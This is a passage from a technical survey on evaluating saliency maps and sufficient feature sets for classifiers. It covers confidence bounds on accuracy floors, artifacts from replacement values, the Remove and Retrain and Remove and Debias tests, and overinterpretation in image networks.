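The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion. White scored the trees on new inputs but scored FLEX on the same inputs used to fit it, which would hide the kind of overfitting that hurt the trees. FLEX's curve also keeps the top k weights of one fitted model, so it follows a fixed ranking, as an insertion curve does. Even if a curve always rises, a user who needs a minimum AUC still has to check which sizes reach it.

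### Finding the smallest size that meets the floor

Suppose a feature-compression curve has the following values, and the floor is an accuracy of 92%. The last two columns give the lower bounds for test sets of two different sizes:

| Features kept | Measured accuracy | Lower bound, 1,000 inputs | Lower bound, 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
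| 25% | 93.1% | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 91.6% | 90.2% | 91.1% |
| 5% | 84.0% | 82.1% | 83.4% |
| 2% | 61.0% | 58.5% | 60.2% |

Going by the measured accuracies, 25% of the features are enough. But a different sample of test inputs would have given a slightly different accuracy. A one-sided 95% lower bound allows for this:

lower bound = p − 1.645·√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of test inputs. If the true accuracy is below the floor, the lower bound will reach the floor only about 5% of the time. (The formula is an approximation. An exact binomial calculation gives slightly lower bounds but the same decisions here.)

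With 1,000 test inputs, the bound at 25% of the features is 91.8%, so the smallest size that passes is 50%. With 10,000 inputs, the bound is 92.7%, and 25% passes. About 1,440 inputs would have been enough if the measured accuracy had stayed at 93.1%. A larger test set can therefore halve the size of the smallest feature set that passes, even with the same classifier and search.

A feature set can fail this test and still be large enough. At 10% of the features, a little doubt remains even with 10,000 inputs, because the upper bound on accuracy is 92.1%, just above the floor.

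Testing several sizes also raises the chance that one passes by luck. A simple precaution is to choose the sizes in advance, test them from largest to smallest, and stop at the first one that fails. This keeps the overall risk of accepting a size whose accuracy is below the floor at about 5%, provided the feature search used different data from the tests.

"At least 92%" and "at most two points below the full model" set the same line on this graph, but the second is easier to establish because the full and reduced models run on the same test inputs and make many of the same mistakes. Suppose that cutting the features to 25% makes 12 correct answers wrong and 3 wrong answers correct out of 1,000 inputs, a net loss of 0.9 points. Since only 15 answers changed, the 95% upper bound on the loss is about 1.5 points. The 1,000 inputs are therefore enough to show that the smaller set meets the relative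 floor, although they were too few for the absolute one.

### Plateau, knee and collapse

In this example, accuracy hardly changes between 100% and 25% of the features (the plateau). The curve starts to bend at around 10% (the knee). Accuracy then falls by 7.6 points between 10% and 5% of the features, and by another 23 between 5% and 2% (the collapse). Part of a collapse can come from the replacement values rather than from lost information, and a plateau can just mean that the features are redundant.

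The area under a curve does not reveal where these parts are. Here is the same curve next to one for a second classifier:

| Features kept | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| 25% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| 10% | 91.6% | 90.5% |
| 5% | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| 2% | 61.0% | 87.0% |
| Average over the range | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The averages are calculated by joining the measured points with straight lines. They are equal and above the 92% floor, but only the first classifier's measured accuracy meets that floor with 25% of the features. With 2% of the features, the second classifier is 26 percentage points more accurate. The two differ most at small feature sizes, which cover little of the horizontal axis and so have little influence on the average.

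The area under an insertion curve depends on how many pixels are informative, as well as on how well they are ranked. In one of the artificial tests in *AttributionLab* (2023), the best possible curve rises in a straight line as the informative pixels are added, then stays at 1. If a share q of the pixels is informative, the area is 1 − q/2. A perfect ranking therefore gets 0.95 when 10% of the pixels are informative and 0.70 when 60% are, so an area of 0.70 could come from a perfect ranking or a poor one.

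Selvaraj and colleagues tried to include size in a single score. For regions large enough to give the correct class, they divided the share of confidence recovered by the share of the image kept. This score has a similar weakness. A region that recovers half the confidence with 5% of the image scores 10, and so does one that recovers all of it with 10%, but only the second is usable for someone who needs 90% of the confidence.

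The curve may steepen again after the knee, the point where the next feature brings only a small gain, so the knee isn't a reliable place to stop adding features. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2012), in *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features*, give an example with two classes that make up 30% and 70% of cases. The best guess without any features is wrong 30% of the time. Adding the better of two features lowers the error to 22%, and then adding the other lowers it to 12.3%, so the second gain (9.7 points) is larger than the first (8 points). A feature that brings no improvement can also make later ones useful, so they reject the size of the improvement as a simple stopping rule. A performance floor doesn't have this problem, because it depends on the curve's level, not its slope.

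Some curves peak in the middle. A classifier trained on limited data can get worse as features are added, which researchers call the peaking phenomenon. If the exact probabilities were known, an extra feature could never increase the error of the best possible classifier, as Kuncheva and colleagues prove for independent yes-or-no features. When Banjafar and von Rudorff predicted the total energy of molecules, their model was most accurate with 777 features, though it needed only 422 to meet the accuracy floor. With two other ways of describing the molecules, the peak was narrow and accuracy worsened quickly on both sides. A curve drawn from a few widely spaced feature counts could miss a peak that narrow.

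### Losses that the average hides

A class that makes up 5% of the data can fall from 90% to 50% accuracy and lower overall accuracy by only two points (0.05 × 40). In the worked example, that would take the total from 94.0% to 92.0%, which still meets the floor. Even the 0.9-point loss at 25% of the features could mean that one such class lost 18 points, or more if the other classes improved.

The solution is to draw a separate curve for each class, or for any other group that matters, and give each one its own floor. This requires much more test data. A test set of 1,000 inputs would contain only about 50 from this class. If the classifier gets 45 of them right, its measured accuracy is 90%, but the exact lower bound is only about 80%. Li and Ji's 5,120 test images included only 20 for each of the 256 classes. Even if the classifier gets all 20 right, the lower bound for that class is 86%,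 so the test set was too small to show that any class met a 90% floor. With many classes, one may have to combine them into larger groups or collect more data for those where mistakes are most serious.

FLEX's results on Yeast, a dataset of genes with 14 possible labels, show how large the differences can be. Precision, the share of FLEX's positive predictions that match the classifier's, was between 0.68 and 0.88 when pooled over all labels, depending on the classifier FLEX imitated. For three rare labels it was only 0.11 to 0.27 even with all the features, so most of the time when FLEX predicted one of these labels, the classifier had not.

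Masks chosen separately for each input need a similar check. An average retained score of 0.9 could mean that every input scores 0.9, or that nine in ten score 1.0 and the rest score zero. Plotting the average score alongside the share of inputs that individually meet the floor distinguishes these cases.

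## Telling lost information from damage done by the replacement

When a classifier's performance collapses as features are removed, it may have lost the evidence it needs, or the masked input may be so unlike the training data that the classifier fails even though enough evidence remains. The second effect can be very large, as the gap between the frozen and retrained networks in Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet test showed.

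This problem affects saliency maps, constrained selection and feature-compression curves. An occlusion map can give a region a high score only because the grey square itself disrupts the network's prediction. A search for a small sufficient set may keep extra features to offset the damage, or drop a necessary feature because the replacement happens to supply similar evidence. A feature-compression curve may bend too early.

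Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, estimated how much of the accuracy loss comes from lost information and how much from damage done by the replacement. They blurred the pixels of ImageNet photographs in ranked order, first starting with the most important and then starting with the least important. Each time, they measured the area above the accuracy curve, which is larger when accuracy falls faster. The damage from blurring unimportant pixels cannot exceed the second area, but blurring important pixels may do more damage because they form different patterns.

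To allow for this, they repeated both tests with masks taken from other photographs and shifted by 10 to 100 pixels. A borrowed mask has a realistic shape but no connection with the image, so both orders should remove about the same amount of information. Any difference between the two areas should then come from damage:

damage when important pixels go first ≤ U + (F with borrowed masks − U with borrowed masks)

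Suppose F is 0.12, U is 0.03, and the borrowed masks give 0.07 and 0.05. The damage is at most 0.05, so lost information accounts for at least 0.07 of the 0.12. In Brocki and Chung's test on ResNet-50, all four gradient-based maps still do better than a random ranking after this correction. The bound assumes that borrowed masks do as much damage on average as an image's own masks, and that losing information never raises accuracy, which is not always true.

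### How the replacement affects the ranking

A linear classifier with two features is enough to show the effect of the replacement. Take

score = 2·x1 + x2

and the input (1, 5), which scores 7. With zero as the replacement, removing x1 costs 2 and removing x2 costs 5. Removing x2 first therefore gives the better deletion area, 1.0 compared with 2.5. Occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients all rank x2 first in this example, because they take account of the feature's value as well as its weight. A plain gradient map looks only at the weights and ranks x1 first.

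Now suppose "removing" a feature means adding a random number between 0 and 1 to it. On average, this changes the score by 1 for x1 and by 0.5 for x2. The gradient map now ranks the features correctly by effect, and the other three methods rank them in the wrong order.

*Back to the Baseline* generalises both cases. It proves that the first group of methods has the best possible deletion score for any linear classifier when the replacement is zero. Its second proposition, that gradient maps are optimal with added noise, is incorrect as written. The noise is never negative, so in this example it raises the classifier's score, and the gradient order has a deletion area of 8.25, worse than the 8.0 for the opposite order. The gradient order puts the largest changes first, so it would have the best deletion area if the noise were subtracted. The best map therefore still depends on the replacement,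 even for the simplest classifiers.

As in the loan example, the replacement also affects which sets of features are sufficient. With a floor of 5.5, both features are necessary if removed features are replaced with zero, but x1 alone is enough if they are replaced with their values in the average input, say (0, 4).

The evidence for deep networks is experimental. *Back to the Baseline* compared more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet-50, using 11 replacements for the removed pixels, including noise, constant colours, shuffled or averaged nearby pixels, and filters that keep only part of an image's fine or coarse detail. The methods' deletion rankings varied widely between replacements, but their insertion rankings were much more stable.

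However, insertion is stable because maps score well when they quickly bring the network back to familiar inputs. The researchers measured how far each partly masked image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while deletion earned most of its score on fairly normal images. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, so a map can score well by making the image familiar early, without identifying what the network relies on in a complete photograph.

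Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area does not solve the problem, because the resulting rankings of 12 methods still depended on which of 10 replacements the researchers used. The tests of Ra-NEM and Learn to Rank both used this difference as a main score, so their narrower leads could also depend on the replacement.

### Searching for a neutral replacement

A good replacement should remove the information in a region and keep the image close to the training data. None of the standard replacements tested in *Back to the Baseline* did both well, and those that removed more information generally produced images less like the training data. Most were also not neutral, because the network usually still predicted some class with confidence when the researchers replaced the whole image.

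Filling the gap with a realistic generated image can restore the removed evidence, as in the earlier example of the car and the traffic light. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator may replace the removed snow with new snow, so the snow wrongly appears unimportant.

The paper therefore proposes a replacement designed for each network: an image that the network sees as empty. If h(x) is the list of values that enter the network's last layer, the method searches for an image x that minimises

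‖h(x)‖²

which is the sum of the squares of those values. To make the result look more natural, the search keeps the overall mix of coarse and fine detail at the average for the dataset and changes only how the detail is arranged. The resulting images differ greatly between networks.

This replacement balanced removal and familiarity better than the standard ones, but partly by design. The paper measures removal by how far the network's output values fall, and when h(x) is zero, only the last layer's constant terms contribute to the output. An all-zero internal representation also cannot be very far from the smallest representation among the training images. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that deletion scores made with this replacement identify the right features.

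### Black patches in breast scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tests saliency maps for a classifier that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The classifier is a transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and uses "attention" weights to combine information between them. Attention masking can therefore remove a patch by making the network ignore it, without filling the patch with another value.

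The table shows deletion areas (lower is better) for a random order and for the two best maps, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which combines gradients with the attention weights of successive layers:

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
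| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Replacing patches with black lowered confidence almost as fast in a random order as in the best order. The black value was far below anything in the scans, so the black patches themselves probably caused most of the fall. With attention masking, the gap between Grad-CAM and the random order grew from 0.008 to 0.176.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the maps depends strongly on the replacement, but their results do not support this well. The same two maps led with all four replacements, and the differences between those two were within the margin of error. The replacement had a much clearer effect on whether the test could distinguish a good map from a random one. They also say that maps perform about as well as random masking under fixed-intensity replacement, but this held only for black replacement. The test covered 116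 scans and one classifier with 57% accuracy, so other classifiers may behave differently.

### Impossible network connections

In tabular data, a replacement can produce an impossible row. In the intrusion-detection datasets that El-Mahmoud and colleagues audited, for example, it can produce a non-TCP connection with TCP flags. Standard LIME can also produce a connection whose maximum packet length is smaller than its average packet length.

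Suppose two classifiers give identical outputs for every possible connection. El-Mahmoud and colleagues proved that an explanation method that queries only possible connections must explain both classifiers in the same way. A method that also queries impossible connections can explain them differently, although their outputs would never differ in use.

They then compared standard LIME with their protocol-aware version, which repairs rule violations, using three classifiers on each of four datasets. One of their measures was repeatability, the overlap between the top features in repeated runs. Overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list, so two top-five lists with three features in common have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43. Standard LIME scored a perfect 1.0 in six of the 12 comparisons. In those six, the protocol-aware version averaged 0.575, with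 scores of 0.48, 0.39, 0.69, 0.86, 0.43 and 0.60.

Perfect repeatability was therefore no evidence that the explanation described the classifier's behaviour on real traffic. The new version also changed how LIME draws its samples, which may have caused part of the drop in repeatability, so the lower figure does not show that this behaviour is hard to explain. More samples per run might make the results more repeatable.

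A second measure was the correlation between a feature's importance score and the change in output after replacing the feature's value with its average. This correlation changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons, including all four for the neural network. It is unclear which version to trust more on this measure, because inserting an average can itself break the network rules, and the researchers did not measure how often it did.

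### Remove and Retrain

Hooker and colleagues' solution was to let the classifier get used to the replacement. Their test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), has six steps:

1. Train a network and make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
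5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are five networks, and average their accuracy.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

Accuracy should fall faster when a better map chooses which features to remove. Hooker and colleagues included two controls that don't depend on the network, a random ranking and an edge detector. They used ImageNet and photographs of birds and food.

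The basic gradient methods seemed to work without retraining, but with retraining, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals) were no better than the random ranking. Neither was SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image. But squaring these maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, gave results far better than random.

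Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, which is closer to testing whether a set of pixels is sufficient. The methods differed little in this test because keeping even a random selection of pixels preserved most of the accuracy, as keeping evenly spaced pixels did in Vandenhirtz and Vogt's tests.

### Information in the shape of the mask

A retrained network can also learn the class from the shape of the mask, as it can when a selector encodes the class in its choice of features. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10 it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

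They divide the information about the class in a masked image into three parts:

information in the masked image = information in the remaining pixel values + information in the mask − information in the mask that the masked image hides

If every removed pixel has the same colour, the network can easily detect where the mask is, and the last term is close to zero. A map that outlines the object accurately may then score badly, because the outline itself keeps accuracy high. This could explain why some maps did worse than a random ranking in Hooker and colleagues' tests, since a random mask contains no information about the class.

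Rong and colleagues' alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the mask harder to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each diagonal one by 1/12. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 100 and the diagonal ones 40, the new pixel's brightness is 80. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the averages.

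The researchers ranked eight maps on CIFAR-10 and measured the agreement between different tests as a rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship:

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first vs least important first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first vs least important first, frozen | 0.01 | 0.58 |
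| Retrained vs frozen, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained vs frozen, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When the test retrains the classifier and removes the most important pixels first, changing only the replacement moved SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients from last to first among four related maps. SmoothGrad's poor results in the original ROAR tests may therefore be partly due to the constant colour that replaced the removed pixels.

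Rong and colleagues recommend skipping the retraining because frozen and retrained rankings agreed so well. Skipping it cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. The agreement and the speed are good reasons to use neighbour averages for comparing maps, but two tests that agree can still share a bias. Frozen and retrained accuracy can also differ even when they rank the maps similarly, so the agreement does not show that a particular set of features meets an accuracy floor.

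### The objection from the data processing inequality

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* identifies a bias in both ROAR and ROAD. The data processing inequality implies that processing a message cannot add information about its source, so blurring a finished saliency map without using the network again cannot add information about the network. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. A different smoothing filter had similar effects.

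A map can score better while containing less information. Suppose the label always equals the first of two pixels, and the second is a coin flip. A map marks the first pixel as most important for one model and the second pixel for another. Removing the marked pixel and retraining gives 50% accuracy in the first case and 100% in the second. If processing makes the map always mark the first pixel, retrained accuracy is 50% in both cases. This is the best possible score for the map, but the map no longer distinguishes the two models.

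The blurring results alone do not prove that the tests are biased, because blurring could make a noisy map more accurate without adding information, just as averaging several noisy measurements can. Comparing two random masks gives stronger evidence. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% after removing half the pixels at random but only 28% after removing a random rectangle of the same area. Neither mask contains information about the network, so the difference comes entirely from their shape. Among unblurred maps, the patchiness of the masks accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

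*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a sign of this on CIFAR-10. Its saliency method did slightly worse under ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, and smoothing its maps removed most of the difference.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the classifier to reduce the mismatch between normal and masked inputs. Its test measured the quality of explanations better than earlier tests did on several types of data. Fine-tuning starts from the original classifier, so it should change the classifier less than training from scratch would, but the test still runs on a modified classifier.

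### Keeping the same amount of text

A comparison can also be unfair because one method removes more of the input than another. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in a test for language models. The test keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score and blanks out the rest. It then measures how much the model's next-word predictions change. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more words, so the predictions change less.

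On film reviews with the language model Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most real methods kept about 20. The random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62 words.

Their correction raises every score s to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

average of s^α = π

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01 average about 0.36. For a target average of 0.5, α is 0.5, and taking square roots gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The ranking of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeated the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and averaged the results.

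After the correction, the random scores came last on average in the test that keeps important words, for both Llama and Mistral. But most methods beat them only when the text kept more than half of its words, which is discouraging for anyone using the methods' scores to choose a small sufficient set.

The correction equalises the expected number of words but does not make the altered text any more natural, as Huang and Chan acknowledge. In the version that removes important words, a score of 1 means that the predictions changed as much as they would if every word were blank. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, every method's average with Llama was above 1.5. Removing some of the words therefore changed the predictions more than removing all of them, which suggests that the unnatural text affects the scores. Grad-ELLM also ranks first with Llama in this version only because of BoolQ, since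 three other methods have higher averages over the remaining four datasets.

### A checking order

The cheapest checks should come first:

1. **Try several replacements.** Use different kinds, such as the average, a blur and neighbour averages for images, or values from real rows for tables. If a set of features meets the floor with only one of them, report it as sufficient for that replacement only.
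2. **Add a random control.** Remove the same number of features in a similar shape, with the same replacement. If performance falls about as much as it does for the features ranked most important, the test cannot tell a good ranking from a bad one. Masks borrowed from other images are a convenient control because their shapes are realistic.
3. **Check the distribution.** Compare the masked inputs with training inputs in the network's internal representation, and check table rows against any known rules. Also run the classifier on an input made entirely of replacement values. If it confidently predicts a class, the replacement is supplying evidence.
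4. **Retrain.** Train several networks on masked inputs and compare their accuracy with that of the frozen classifier on the same inputs, including the random control.

If both accuracies fall, the mask has probably removed information about the class. If only the frozen accuracy falls, the masked inputs still contain enough information, but that information may come from the shape of the mask, which training a network on the masks alone would test. If only the retrained accuracy falls, the retraining probably went wrong, since the original network's weights already do better on the same inputs.

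## What a small set that keeps accuracy does and does not show

Sometimes accuracy doesn't fall much, whether the classifier is frozen or retrained, even though the remaining pixels look like noise. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter and colleagues found this in image networks from 2015 and 2016. They call it overinterpretation, which means that a classifier assigns a class high confidence based on parts of an image that mean nothing to a person.

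They ran the backward selection step of SIS on the CIFAR-10 images and kept the last 5% of the pixels to be removed. The selection always aimed to preserve the class that the network had predicted, right or wrong, so it never used the true label. They tested the frozen networks on the masked images, then trained new networks on masked training images. The table gives the accuracies in percent:

| Network | Full images | Chosen 5%, frozen | Random 5%, frozen | Chosen 5%, retrained | Random 5%, retrained |
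|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.17 | 94.76 | 10.08 | 94.96 | 51.27 |
| ResNet20 | 92.52 | 92.48 | 9.98 | 92.49 | 50.25 |
| VGG16 | 93.69 | 93.27 | 10.02 | 92.60 | 53.66 |

The frozen networks were slightly more confident on the chosen pixels than on the full images. Four people who classified 100 images showing only those pixels averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. They reached 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half.

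On ImageNet, Inception v3 was 77.2% accurate on full images and 73.9% accurate on the 10% of pixels selected using the model itself. New networks trained on those pixels reached 71.4%, but networks trained on a random 10% reached 64.5%, so selecting the pixels added only about seven points.

The pixel sets for individual photographs often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table behind it, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues warn that a classifier like this could fail on photographs from a different source.

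### Two readings of the result

Carter and colleagues argue that if a classifier relies on senseless pixels, a faithful explanation should show them. A method that favours sensible-looking explanations would hide the fault. This is right, but finding a small sufficient set of pixels does not show that the classifier relies on those pixels when it processes the whole image.

Suppose six pixels in an image each add a point for "dog", four others each add a point for "cat", and removed pixels add nothing. The classifier's confidence in "dog" is σ(2·(dog points − cat points)):

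| Pixels kept | Dog points | Cat points | Confidence in "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 6 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Two dog pixels | 2 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Three dog pixels | 3 | 0 | 0.998 |
| Two cat pixels | 0 | 2 | 0.02 |
| All except three dog pixels | 3 | 4 | 0.12 |

The classifier counts all ten pixels, yet keeping any two dog pixels gives the same score as keeping all ten, and keeping any three gives a higher one. Keeping only two cat pixels makes the classifier 98% confident of "cat". Backward selection finds such sets easily because it starts by removing the evidence against the class whose score must be preserved.

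Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, showed that this can happen in real networks. They took four random ImageNet photographs and five random labels, and ran the gradient version of SIS on a vision transformer for each of the 20 combinations. Every run found a set of pixels that the network assigned to the random label with more than 90% confidence. They conclude that a sufficient set need not show what the network used for its original decision, and compare the search to an adversarial attack, which manipulates an input to produce a wrong output. Four photographs are a small sample, but success in every run suggests that such sets are common.

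Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, turn this objection into a test. They make a saliency map for each label a and require its insertion area to stay close to the network's confidence in that label on the full image:

α·f(x, a) ≤ insertion area ≤ f(x, a)/β

where α and β are at most 1 and ideally close to it. They call the first inequality completeness and the second soundness. Most tests of saliency maps check only completeness. For one CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird, the network's confidence in "frog" was at most 0.00001, but a mask optimised for "frog" had an insertion area of 0.71. The mask for "bird" had 0.90.

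One can check sufficient sets in a similar way, by repeating the search for several wrong labels with the same floor. If the resulting sets are about as small as the one for the predicted class, the small size of that set is not evidence that the classifier relies on those features.

### Evidence that the choice of pixels encodes the class

The retraining results seem to answer this objection, because pixels that merely trigger one network should be of little use to a new one. But a new network could also learn to read the class from the choice of pixels, as happens with some selector networks. Carter and colleagues trained each type of network on the pixels chosen by the others, which makes it possible to look for signs of this. The table combines those results with the earlier ones:

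| Network that chose the pixels | Its own frozen accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.48 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| ResNet18 | 94.76 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| VGG16 | 93.27 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |
| None (full images) | n/a | 92.52 | 95.17 | 93.69 |

Accuracy depends mostly on which network selected the pixels and hardly at all on which network was trained on them. ResNet20 reaches 92.5% accuracy on full images, but 94.9% when trained on the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 selected. Since removing pixels cannot add information about what is in a photograph, the improvement must come from ResNet18's selection, which it made after processing the whole image.

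Carter and colleagues conclude that the chosen pixels contain valid signals that any of the architectures can use. The results fit encoding at least as well, meaning that which pixels ResNet18 chose could reveal its prediction. A new network that learned to recover the prediction this way would be about as accurate as ResNet18.

The ImageNet results suggest the same thing. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Training Inception v3 on chosen pixels instead of random ones raised its first-guess accuracy by seven percentage points but slightly lowered its top-5 accuracy, from 85.4% to 83.7%. For ResNet-50, the advantage of chosen pixels was ten points on the first guess but just over one point in top-5 accuracy. This pattern would be expected if the chosen pixels mainly convey the original network's first guess and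 leave little evidence for the true class when that guess is wrong.

These comparisons do not show how much of the retrained accuracy comes from encoding. A direct test would measure accuracy on the chosen pixels with an evaluator trained on random masks, as EVAL-X does. Carter and colleagues trained networks on random 5% subsets of pixels, but they report the networks' accuracy only on random subsets and full images, not on the chosen pixels.

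Another test would be to assign each photograph a random class, select pixels that trigger that class, and train a new network to predict the class from those pixels. The assigned classes would be unrelated to the photographs, so any accuracy above chance (10%) on new images would have to come from the selection.

### Different sets for the same decision

The pixels selected using one ResNet18 gave that network an accuracy of 94.8%. A second ResNet18, trained from a different random starting point, was 25.8% accurate on the same pixels. ResNet20 reached 29.2% and VGG16 reached 27.5%. Random pixels gave about 10%, so the selected pixels contain some evidence that other networks can use, but most of their effect is specific to the network used to select them.

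People were 19.2% accurate, and frozen networks that had not chosen the pixels did only a little better, so low human accuracy is weak evidence of a special difference between people and networks. The comparison is rough because the people saw pixels chosen by earlier versions of the three networks. The new networks were also trained on a whole set of masked images, whereas the people had no practice examples.

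A single network can have many sufficient sets for one image. In the dog example, there are 15 pairs of dog pixels, and three of them can be chosen without overlap. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) gives an example in which ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a tennis player as "racket". Two small sets that included part of the racket were each enough to preserve this class, with a confidence of about 0.23. Part of the player's shorts was also enough, with a confidence of 0.25. Someone who saw only one of the first two sets would not learn that the network associates the shorts with rackets. However, the third set does not show that the shorts affected the decision while the racket was visible.

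Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, counted sets made of larger regions. They divided each ImageNet photograph into a 7×7 grid and searched for small groups of squares that kept at least 90% of the original confidence. Their most thorough search found more than one non-overlapping set for about 18% of the photographs, or about 31% if two sets could share one square. Their table of averages gives higher counts that do not fit these percentages, but *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) also reports about 30% when sets can share one square. These searches did not cover every combination of squares, so they may have missed some sets.

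The search algorithm also affects where the selected pixels are. On CIFAR-10, with the same ResNet18, the gradient version of SIS selected pixels near the image edges much more often than the original version did. Carter and colleagues used the gradient version on ImageNet, where the selected pixels were also concentrated at the edges, and concluded that Inception v3 relies heavily on backgrounds. The algorithm may account for some of the concentration at the edges.

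### Results from newer networks

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) searched for small sufficient sets of pixels in 15 image networks, including large modern ones, in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. They used ReX, which tests combinations of image regions, ranks the pixels by their estimated influence on the class, and restores them in that order until the network returns its original class.

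Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the average set covered about 5% of the image for ConvNeXt-V2 Huge and the billion-parameter transformer EVA Giant, the best-known large networks in the test. It covered about 10% for ViT Large, 14% for the ResNets and 25% for the Inception networks. The sets also differed in location. The average overlap between the best networks of each type was between 0.14 and 0.30, where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets.

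Small sets are therefore not limited to the older networks that Carter and colleagues studied. But Kelly and colleagues did not train new networks on the selected pixels or test whether people could recognise them, so they replicated only part of the earlier work.

The meaning of a set's size is also unclear. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting, but they also note that a network must cope well with heavily masked images to recognise a small set. A small set could therefore be a sign of robustness.

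The size of the set also depends on the search method. For Inception v3, Carter and colleagues found sets that averaged 9% of the image and kept at least 90% confidence. Kelly and colleagues' sets averaged about 24%, even though they only had to preserve the class. Not all of this difference comes from the search, because the studies used different photographs and separately trained versions of the network, and Carter and colleagues searched only images that the network had classified confidently.

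The two studies disagree about misclassified images. Carter and colleagues found that these images had smaller sufficient sets and took this as a sign that overinterpretation harms accuracy. Kelly and colleagues found that they had larger sets, by 2.6% of the image on average. The results may differ because one study required the set to reach a fixed confidence and the other required only the same class. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the size of a sufficient set is not a reliable warning that a prediction is wrong.

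### Sufficient and necessary features

A set is sufficient if it preserves the decision on its own, and necessary if removing only that set changes the decision. In the dog example, a single dog pixel is sufficient, since it alone gives the class "dog" with a confidence of 0.88. It is not necessary, because the five remaining dog pixels still outnumber the four cat pixels. Any three dog pixels are sufficient, and they are also necessary because removing them changes the class to "cat".

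A feature can also be necessary without being sufficient, like either ear in the version of the ear classifier that needs both.

In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) used ReX on three image networks and three datasets to measure how much the requirement matters. On average, about 4% of an image was sufficient to preserve the class. They needed about 53% for a set that was both sufficient and necessary and also reproduced the original confidence to four decimal places. They added pixels in a fixed order, so smaller sets of this kind may exist. Still, "this network needs only 4% of the image" is a much weaker claim than it sounds, because the 4% only has to preserve the class.

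In one photograph, ResNet-50 recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A tiny set of pixels preserved the class, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A larger set was both sufficient and necessary for the class, and gave a confidence of 0.76. When Kelly and Chockler removed that set, the network classified the image as "toilet seat". To match the original confidence of 0.6 exactly, they had to keep 82% of the image, including many pixels that slightly weakened the evidence for a washbasin.

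A sufficient set does not guarantee the class when more of the same image is visible. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that ResNet-50 classified as a ladybird, as it did the full photograph. Restoring a few more of the original pixels (the paper gives the number as both 10 and 20) changed the class to a young newt. In the dog example, adding two cat pixels to a single dog pixel also changes the class, to "cat".

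### Ensembles, input dropout and training on the foreground

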